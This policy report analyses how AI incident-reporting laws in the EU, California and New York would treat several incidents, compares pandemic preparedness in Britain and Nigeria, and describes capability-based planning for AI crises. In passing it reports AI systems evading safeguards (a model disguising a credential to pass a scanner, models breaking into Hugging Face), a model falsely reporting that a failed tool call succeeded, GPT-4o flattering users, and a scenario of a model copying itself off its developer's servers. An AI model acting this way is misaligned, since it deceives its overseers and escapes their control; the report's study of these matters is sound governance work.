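It is unclear whether companies must already report incidents under Article 73, because the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. These sections now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in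 the postponed sections, so a company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until those rules apply.

General-purpose models are a clearer case. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not delay the reporting duties for the largest ones. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

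None of these laws requires developers to report near misses in general, although a near miss can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. The deception clause in SB 53 comes closest. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar to what the clause describes when it disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. A developer must report such an event only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer judges that first. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this.

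### Four incidents under the definitions

The table below shows how the definitions would have applied if they had been in force when each incident happened. The entries are readings of the legal text, not rulings by any authority. The EU column shows only whether the event fits the definition, not whether the developer had a duty to report it.

| Incident | EU: serious incident? | California and New York: critical safety incident? |
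|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4o update that flattered users | Uncertain. Flattery is not a listed harm, but a death or a serious mental health crisis would count if the update contributed to it. | Almost certainly not. The model did not escape control or deceive OpenAI, and the harm was not of a kind the law lists as catastrophic. |
| A spam network spread over many Claude accounts | Probably not. Spam is a nuisance, and Anthropic reported no serious harm from it. | No. None of the four kinds fits. |
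| A model claiming that a failed tool call succeeded | Not by itself. It would count if someone relied on the claim and suffered serious harm. | Probably not. The model deceives the user, not the developer, and an invented playlist does not increase catastrophic risk. |
| Sexualised images of real people made with Grok | Probably. Making them may breach EU duties that protect privacy and children's rights. | Probably not. The images are not a listed catastrophe, and no known death or injury resulted from a loss of control. |

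Even if the Grok images were a serious incident, Grok's developer, xAI, might not have had to report them. A general image generator is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 probably would not apply. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, which covers models with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether the model that produced the images is one of them.

It is unclear which users' mental health crises the GPT-4o update contributed to, if any. Article 73 partly allows for this uncertainty about causation, because a provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely and can send an incomplete report first. But when harm develops slowly, a provider may not learn of any individual case that would start the reporting deadline.

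The difficulty with the spam network is deciding what to count. Sidhu and colleagues list an open problem of this kind, which is how to count harm from one model when the harm is spread across many people or deployments.

SB 53 also failed to cover a much more serious event, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this narrower law after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. The break-in seems to have fallen outside SB 53 because there were no reported injuries, the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, and the deception clause concerns deceiving the developer, not breaking into another company. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks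 like a better fit, though that is also uncertain.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in despite the gap, then asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The state also had other powers. Its attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about AI agents that had reportedly bypassed protections.

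New York will have the same gap from January unless its legislators change the definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot available in its own app and on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk's company xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, developed it. In December 2025, the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a Virginia lawsuit quoted in HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Users could then have Grok digitally undress a real person, including a child, by giving it a photograph and a few words.

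Two research groups tried to measure the result. One of them, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). The group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% appeared to show women, and an AI model judged that 2% showed people aged 18 or under.

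The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that depicted children. FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) reports these figures from the Virginia complaint and adds that nearly 30% of the flagged images of children were still public at least a week later.

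Because the images appeared publicly on a large platform, regulators did not need an incident report to find out about them. They responded with laws on online safety, platforms, privacy and consumer protection:

| Date | Authority | Step | Law or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Asked X to explain itself by 9 January | Online Safety Act |
| The same week | European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026 | Digital Services Act |
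| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation into X | Online Safety Act |
| Mid-January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation | Attorney general's enforcement powers |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation | Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | ICO | Opened an investigation into X and xAI | Data protection law |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrowed its investigation to illegal content | Online Safety Act |
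| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies | State consumer protection laws |
| 2 December | EU | Began to ban AI tools that make such images | Amended AI Act |

X first responded by restricting image editing on the social network to paying subscribers. The Virginia complaint alleges that this raised X's revenue from in-app purchases by 18% in a single day, while the separate app remained free. On 15 January, about three weeks after AI Forensics' sample began, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

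The fix was incomplete. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people, even after testers said the subjects had not consented. Virginia's investigators got the same result with ordinary photographs shortly before the state sued in November. When Grok blocked a request, its reply identified the words that had triggered the filter.

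#### Britain

The Online Safety Act covered only part of the problem. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act applies to illegal images that users share with one another, so it could investigate X. The Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for a single user without searching the internet, except that services must check users' ages if the images are pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Parliament had predicted the harm, but it expected people to encounter illegal content mainly through other users or search results.

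Data protection law had no such gap, because it applies to any use of personal data. The ICO can therefore examine how xAI developed and deployed Grok. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports that the ICO's investigation was still under way in October.

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within about a week of opening its case. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that Ofcom then announced it would use its own accounts to test X and Grok in February and March. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that by October the regulator had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography that should have been behind age checks. X had corrected this fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content so that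 it could concentrate on illegal content.

Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. It can eventually fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Meanwhile, xAI's successor had stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content in the separate app. Pressure from Ofcom may therefore have achieved something the Act did not clearly empower it to order.

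#### The EU

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had published three of these assessments and none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. If she is right, the law was broad enough to cover the failure, but it relied on X to decide what to assess.

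The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December, more than ten months after opening it. Legislators, who were already negotiating changes to the AI Act, moved faster. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft had no ban on tools for making non-consensual intimate images and that the European Parliament added one. The amendment also made the European AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large platforms. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools.

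The ban closes the gap that Grok exposed, but it will not help with the next unlisted harm. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones.

#### The United States

CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that California's attorney general began investigating soon after Ofcom did. Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, published in November, mentions the investigation but no result. California's AI incident law, the most prominent in the country, had taken effect less than two weeks before the investigation began, but the Grok images almost certainly did not meet its definition of an incident.

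Virginia and Oregon relied on consumer law instead. They argue that the companies misled users by promising "zero tolerance" for child exploitation while weakening the safeguards against it. Virginia is seeking an injunction, compensation and penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. The courts have not yet decided the cases.

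#### Was it unforeseen?

The images would have surprised few people who work on AI safety. Virginia alleges that most large developers already blocked such images, that Musk pressed staff to loosen Grok's restrictions, and that xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the image tool launched. Vergnolle also thinks the company removed the safeguards or never built them. If these accounts are accurate, xAI neglected a known risk, as OpenAI did by having no test for sycophancy. The Grok case is still a fair test of the law, because the people who wrote the AI incident rules had not planned for it.

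Existing powers let regulators act within days, but decisions have taken much longer, and the response depended on the harm being easy to see. Intimate deepfakes on smaller sites attract less attention. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament found 50 of them, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. EU rules mostly rely on victims to find and report such images, and set no fixed deadline for removing them. New rules in Britain and the United States require removal within 48 hours.

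### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition makes it clear which incidents companies must report and limits the number of reports. It was much clearer whether the four incidents above met California's definition than whether they met the EU's, but none of them met California's.

Incident records suggest that a reporting law with a narrow definition of harm would miss most incidents. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases. Only nine involved physical harm, including five with loss of life. A law that required death or bodily injury would therefore have covered under 2% of the incidents, even though the researchers assumed the worst where the facts were unclear. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%, and 46 involved sexualisation.

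Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template covers harm to users, while a proposed international form also covers groups such as children. In the Grok case, the users were often causing the harm. A company could answer the Commission's question about who was affected and still leave most of the victims out of its report.

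Li and colleagues attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. This is weak evidence that unforeseen harm is rare, because outsiders can seldom tell what a developer anticipated. The databases are also likely to miss slow harms and faults that companies find in testing and have no duty to disclose.

A law could instead require reports of every incident, including near misses. Authorities might then notice harms that are serious only in aggregate, perhaps including those caused by a spam network. The main objection is that nobody could read all the reports. Microsoft alone recorded hundreds of thousands of incidents in its generative AI services in less than four years, or well over 100 a day. Most were presumably ordinary faults that wouldn't concern a safety regulator, but someone would have to sort them from the rest.

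Child protection has a real example of an overloaded recipient. Virginia's complaint says that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, between September and December 2025. That is about 1,100 a day from one company. According to the complaint, police could not initially use more than 90% of them because xAI left out basic information about users and their locations until the center intervened. If the allegation is correct, the worst problem was missing information, and a form with a few compulsory fields would have helped more than a narrower definition.

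The form also needs room for an open-ended description of an unfamiliar failure. The Commission's template has fields for what went wrong and the likely cause, and requires a firm diagnosis only in the final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions can produce uninformative answers. But if developers must choose a cause from a list, their answer may be misleading when the true cause is not on it.

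Short deadlines are useful only if reports lead to action. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review reported terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average. In October, Ofcom found that X's first figures met the target but was still concerned about how effectively X was removing illegal material.

Legislators could use more than one definition of an incident, keeping short deadlines for deaths and other severe harm and asking for periodic summaries of near misses and smaller incidents. Confidentiality might make companies more willing to report. Li and colleagues mention that MITRE, a US research organisation, is developing a confidential incident repository.

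A law could also base the reporting duty on what the developer does instead of on the harm. A company would have to report whenever it withdrew a model, suspended access or urgently changed its safeguards because of the model's behaviour. This would have covered the GPT-4o rollback and X's restrictions on Grok without anyone having to predict flattery or sexualised images. But it would not cover a failure that the company ignored, and it might discourage companies from withdrawing a model when they should.

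There is little evidence yet on how many reports the current laws produce. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised annual summaries, but only from January 2027. The summaries will not include events like the Hugging Face break-in if developers decide the definition doesn't cover them.

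## Government crisis plans: influenza, polio and a pilot for AI

To act on an incident report, a government needs response capabilities, meaning things it can do in a crisis, such as making a company take a model offline. Governments have rarely had to use these capabilities in an AI emergency, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work in a crisis officials didn't plan for. There is more evidence from epidemics, since Britain prepared for pandemic influenza and then faced COVID-19, and Nigeria built an organisation to eradicate polio and then used much of it against Ebola.

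### Britain and COVID-19

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was one of the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report* that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Hallett chairs the official Covid-19 inquiry, which can compel people to give evidence and called 68 witnesses for this first report.

The government's risk assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease. The 2019 edition assumed that an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and that an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200. COVID-19 matched neither scenario, because it was not influenza and had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023. Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Their scientific advisers considered another outbreak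 of that size likely, but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger.

For small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, officials had a system for testing patients, tracing their contacts and isolating them, with eight specialist beds in England for airborne infections. They had no such system for a pandemic, because they did not expect to stop the disease from spreading. COVID-19 required testing and tracing on the scale of a pandemic, which the government had to build from scratch.

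Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It covered influenza, but officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, that means

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy was meant to help the country cope with deaths on this scale. Planners thought containment would almost certainly fail and intended to encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and imposed a lockdown that nobody had planned.

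Planning for the wrong disease was therefore only part of the problem. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that the failure to plan for prevention was a significantly bigger error than the focus on influenza. He had an interest in criticising a strategy he had inherited, but Hallett also found Britain ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Britain might have handled a severe influenza pandemic badly too, so the failure can't all be treated as a result of predicting the wrong disease.

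Officials had also considered a coronavirus outbreak before Covid-19. In February 2016, they held an exercise about MERS, another coronavirus disease, with 50 imaginary cases and about 650 contacts. They discussed South Korea, which had quarantined some 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before, and agreed on 12 actions. Nobody took responsibility for these actions, and the health department never produced the briefing on South Korea or finished its planning for quarantine. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in an influenza exercise, and its conclusion was that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. In June 2020, 14 of the influenza exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete.

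Some preparations did help, although the best-documented were for a different emergency. In 2019, while planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union, the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about essential supply chains. It could later move the extra staff to the pandemic response. Oliver Dowden, a minister involved in this work, told the inquiry that it had made Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, and his colleague Michael Gove agreed.

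Ministers have a stake in how their own planning is judged, and the same work had taken staff away from pandemic preparation. The board in charge of the influenza programme did not meet for a year from November 2018. Northern Ireland paused its plans for a surge in demand for health and social care and had not resumed them when the pandemic began. Hallett thinks the influenza programme would have missed its deadlines anyway.

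The government had also paid for nine "hibernated" research projects, which scientists design in advance and keep ready to adapt to a new disease. Britain was quick to start research on COVID-19, according to its chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. Hallett wants many more such projects, since the nine had cost only about £3.8 million in more than a decade. But the national infection survey, which other countries came to admire, was not a hibernated project, and researchers had to set it up during the pandemic.

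### Nigeria and Ebola

On 20 July 2014, a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He may have exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital that admitted him. Doctors first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him. On 23 July, Nigerian officials opened an emergency centre to run the response.

Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, count 20 cases in Nigeria, one of them probable rather than confirmed, and eight deaths. They report that contact tracers identified 894 people who might have caught the disease and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms. Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*, count 892 contacts and report that the tracers lost track of only one. Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues (2017), in *Contact tracing following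 outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings*, count 899. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared Nigeria free of Ebola on 20 October.

Nigeria had run its polio campaign from a national emergency centre since October 2012. One incident manager directed the work there, and government departments, donors and international agencies worked through the same structure. The deputy manager of the polio centre took charge of the Ebola centre and brought several staff with him. Vaz and colleagues describe what else the response took from polio:

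| Part of the response | From the polio programme | New or from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The incident manager, several staff and the model of a single centre | A deputy manager from the Lagos State health ministry |
| Contact tracing | Staff who searched for cases of paralysis, and experience of tracking vaccination teams by phone | More tracers, for a total of over 150 in Lagos, and training on Ebola |
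| Work with the public | Experience of persuading families who refused vaccination | An Ebola call centre and new information material |
| Treatment, testing and borders | Some of the trainers | Isolation wards, Ebola tests at a Lagos hospital and screening of travellers |

WHO also moved 25 of its polio staff from other states to the two affected ones. The polio programme contributed mostly people, working habits and experience with software. Its vaccines and plans were no use against Ebola, and Nigeria had to create the specialised parts of the response quickly.

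Those parts caused some of the worst delays. Shuaib and colleagues report that few Nigerian health workers were willing to staff the first isolation ward, because they lacked training and knew that Ebola had killed many of their colleagues abroad. Money was slow to reach the emergency centre, and early news reports frightened some people into drinking large amounts of salt water as a remedy.

Shuaib and colleagues and Vaz and colleagues both give the emergency centre much of the credit, but several of these researchers worked for organisations that had helped to run the response. Other explanations are plausible. *Nigerian response to the 2014 Ebola viral disease outbreak* (Oleribe, Crossey and Taylor-Robinson, 2015) describes the centre as only one of five strengths. Nigeria also had a national disease control agency, effective state epidemiology units and outside support. Since 2008 it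 had trained hundreds of health workers in field epidemiology, partly by having them investigate real outbreaks of cholera, Lassa fever and lead poisoning.

Timing also mattered. Ebola had been spreading elsewhere in West Africa for months, so Nigerian officials had some warning. Doctors diagnosed the first patient within days, whereas the first diagnosis took several weeks in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria*. *Ebola in West Africa* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent experts to Lagos within 72 hours and later helped mobilise 40 Nigerian physicians it had trained.

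We can't know how much difference the polio centre made, because the outbreak can't be rerun without it. But the field epidemiologists are also an example of skills carrying over to a new threat, since they had practised on other diseases and on a poisoning. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* describes how Nigeria kept using its polio centres against other outbreaks from 2014 to 2019.

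However, Oleribe and colleagues write that some states diverted money from other health programmes to Ebola while women and children were dying of malaria and measles.

### Why the outcomes differed

Ebola and COVID-19 are too different for this comparison to show that Nigeria had flexible institutions and Britain had rigid ones. Ebola spreads mainly through close contact, and people seldom have it without symptoms, so tracers who visit every known contact can find nearly all the new cases. COVID-19 spreads through the air, often from people who feel well. Britain also handled Ebola successfully, with three cases and no further infections. Nobody knows whether Nigeria's centre could have contained a disease like COVID-19, which would soon have produced far more than 894 contacts.

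The two governments also had different aims. Nigerian officials set out to stop Ebola, while British planners had assumed that they could not stop a pandemic. If the British planners had prepared for the right virus but kept that assumption, their strategy would still have lacked mass testing.

The similarity between the countries is perhaps more informative. In both, staff and logistics from one emergency were useful in another. Nigeria's polio team was already meeting, collecting data and sending people into the field when Ebola arrived. Much of Britain's pandemic preparation existed only in documents, and the officials responsible for improving it had stopped meeting.

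South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern, but they also show the value of specific preparation. After MERS, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had learned from SARS. Both were using these preparations against COVID-19 within weeks, according to Hallett. They had prepared for particular coronaviruses and then faced a related one, which is an easier transfer than from polio to Ebola.

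These cases make it plausible that an organisation in regular use adapts better than a plan that exists only on paper, and that no organisation can quickly make up for a lack of laboratories or hospital beds. They can't establish a rule, because the countries are few and differ in many ways.

### Planning from capabilities

Hallett recommends that Britain stop relying on a single worst case for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios. Officials had considered this before the pandemic. Katharine Hammond, who led the government's emergency planning unit, told the inquiry that they did not have the staff to do it.

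The same problem is worse for AI emergencies, because there is no long record of past cases. British planners leave an emerging risk out of the national assessment if it is more than two years away or if its estimated likelihood is too low. They treat AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden crisis. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed a form of capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use. Planners ask what a government must be able to do across many possible crises instead of ranking risks, so they need no estimate of likelihood.

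The answer depends on which crises planners choose. The US Department of Homeland Security once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. If planners weight the scenarios equally, a capability useful only against terrorism can score 80%, while one useful only in the other three scores 20%. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

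Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose scenarios for variety. They start with four classes of crisis and divide each in three ways:

| Class | Distinctions between scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Access to the AI is concentrated or widespread; the harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or has not begun to improve itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; the actor is authorised or not; the AI acts alone or a person approves its actions |
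| AI and biology | Intended or not; authorised or not; concentrated or widespread |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or not; concentrated or widespread; acts alone or with approval |

Three distinctions with two values each give eight combinations. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and, if several fitted, chose the most severe. Eight combinations for each of four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the matrix in the paper has 28. The choice of classes and distinctions can still bias the result, but other people can see that choice and object to it.

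Next, the team listed 65 response capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make the ability to cut off a model that people are using. Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for it?
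- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing else could replace it?

They also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from 1 for no noticeable difference to 3 for changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure side effects, from 1 for financial and operational costs alone to 3 for severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people the crisis hardly threatened. Each scenario has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

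A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its goals:

| Rule | Condition | Which capabilities count |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Those that help without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Those that change the course of the crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Those that help and cost only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Those that help and have no substitute |
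| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | The same, but only in existential scenarios |

The score of a capability c is the share of scenarios in which it meets the condition. For the no-regret rule and n scenarios, this is

R(c) = (number of scenarios s in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2) / n.

Here is how the rule works for two capabilities in three invented scenarios:

| Scenario | Set up a joint crisis team | Take the AI model offline |
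|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself from its developer's servers and keeps working through its public service | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | A = 1, E = 3, X = 2 |
| Criminals use a model to attack hospitals that also depend on it for patient care | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | A = 1, E = 2, X = 3 |
| A virus that someone designed with a model's help is already spreading | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1 | A = 0 |

The crisis team meets the no-regret condition in all three scenarios, so it gets 3/3. Taking the model offline meets it only in the first, so it gets 1/3. In the second scenario the side effects are too severe, and in the third the model is no longer the problem. The order reverses under the decisive-only rule. The crisis team never scores 3 for effectiveness, so it gets 0/3, while taking the model offline still gets 1/3.

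The name "no-regret" is slightly too favourable. A capability whose only downside is its financial cost gets the lowest possible score for side effects, however expensive it is. A government could therefore regret buying one if the purchase took staff or funds from something more useful, as Britain's planning for a no-deal exit from the EU did to its influenza programme.

### What the pilot found

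The team rated 13 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if a larger study finds the same, a government could start with these capabilities before deciding which risks it cares about most.

Mobilising institutions was useful in almost all of the 28 scenarios but rarely enough to end a crisis, and under the decisive-only rule it met the condition in only one (4%). The ability to cut off a deployed model had the highest score, meeting the condition in nine scenarios (32%).

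Loss-of-control scenarios needed the most capabilities. At least one required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of carrying out each of 12 essential measures, its chance of carrying out all of them would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. The count is high partly because the team also treated a capability as necessary if another essential measure depended on it. But the true number could be higher, since the team had not rated the other 52 capabilities.

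Governments also seemed less able to improvise in some crises than in others. The team compared what each class of scenario required with what a competent government could provide without special preparation. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could handle part of the response. Similarly, in the Nigerian case, an organisation built for one disease was useful against another.

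Basing a budget on any of these numbers would be unwise. The pilot covered a fifth of the capabilities, and the researchers who built the method also supplied the ratings. Many ratings concern things no government has done, so even an expert could only make an informed guess. The raters also assumed a generically competent government, and Britain's influenza programme shows how far a real one can fall short of its reputation.

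The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five accept any capability with an effectiveness of at least 2 and so are likely to produce similar rankings. The ranking changed substantially under the fifth, stricter rule. "Mobilising institutions" is broad enough to apply to almost any crisis, unlike the specific act of cutting off a deployed model.

The scenarios may also lean towards rapid progress in AI. The team compared them with five possible worlds in 2030 described by Britain's Government Office for Science. Every scenario fitted at least two of these worlds, but only 14% fitted the one in which AI develops slowly. The pilot shows little more than that a small team can carry out the procedure. A full study would need to rate 65 × 28 = 1,820 combinations, several times each, so Mengesha and colleagues are considering whether language models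 could do some of the rating.

### General resilience or specific preparation?

The pilot's emphasis on coordination is part of a wider argument that governments should spend more on the general ability to absorb shocks. Mengesha argues that even 99% reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and that AI companies and governments have done much less to prepare for failures than to prevent them. Companies tend to do too little because a company that slows down or keeps emergency staff pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit.

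Uncertainty about danger makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which a group suffers a disaster unless its members contribute enough to prevent it. When players do not know how much is enough, contributions fall sharply, even among people who want to cooperate. Developers and governments may behave similarly if they cannot agree on how capable an AI model has to be before it is dangerous.

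Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios, so that each can see what the others would do in an emergency. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations each expecting the other to act. A company might post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

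The registry would still rely partly on prediction, because someone would have to choose the scenarios. But a company that planned for a stolen model might discover that it had no emergency contact at its cloud provider, and fixing that would help in many other crises. A more serious objection is that filing a plan does not prove that anyone can carry it out, as Britain's many plans showed. Mengesha would use drills and real incidents to update the scenarios, and drills could also expose plans that don't work.

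Other researchers think the most severe risks need preparation of their own. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has already added AI to its general emergency system. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the country's usual four phases (prevention, monitoring, response and recovery) to generative AI. They cover ten types of incident at four levels of severity.

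Zhang and colleagues do not think this is enough, because most of China's AI rules concern harmful content and ordinary security. They want regulators to require tests for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or escaping human control. Developers would also have to adopt if-then commitments based on the results. They compare this approach to requiring fire-resistant buildings, which helps prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit the losses.

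The case for specific preparation is strongest where a first failure could be irreversible, because nobody could use it to improve the next response. Mengesha accepts much of this, writing that prevention is still the best investment against existential risks and that AI crises may be too severe and too fast for institutions to learn from experience as they did in other fields. His claim is about where extra effort would now do the most good.

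The pilot offers some support for both sides. Mengesha and colleagues compared global catastrophes with existential scenarios and found that nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in at least one global catastrophe. The other four, which involve containing AI's computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure, were useful in existential scenarios but in none of the global catastrophes. General preparation would therefore cover much of what the worst cases require, but it would leave out the means of stopping the AI. Containment may be useful more widely than this suggests, because the comparison excludes less severe crises and the team had not rated the severity of the cyber scenarios.

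The epidemics support the same conclusion. Nigeria's emergency centre could direct contact tracers well, but it relied on a hospital laboratory that could test for Ebola. Similarly, a well-coordinated government could not shut down an escaped model without a way to find the computers running it and the legal power to have them switched off.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with coordination because it takes few resources. They suggest that governments choose a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and check their contacts with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. Hallett's findings are a reason for caution about relying on a lead institution. Britain's lead department for pandemics was the health department, which planned mainly for the health effects, while the Treasury made no economic plan for a pandemic. For emergencies that affect the whole country, she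 recommends replacing the lead department with a committee of senior ministers under the prime minister or deputy prime minister. She also wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published list of who will fix each problem it reveals.

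## How outsiders judge whether a developer is ready for unlisted risks

Outsiders have to rely mostly on documents to judge whether an AI developer is ready for a risk it has not listed, though documents proved a poor guide to Britain's readiness for a pandemic. Anyone can read a company's safety framework and published risk reports. A few reviewers also see confidential material, usually on terms the company sets.

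### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For it, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025 on 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the subject, to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

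The overall score is the average of a developer's scores for identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, which gave it the highest overall score, 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%.

Three of the criteria concern risks that a company has not yet listed:

| What the framework should contain | Scores |
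|---|---|
| A process for finding new kinds of risk before release, such as open-ended red teaming | All twelve companies 10% or less |
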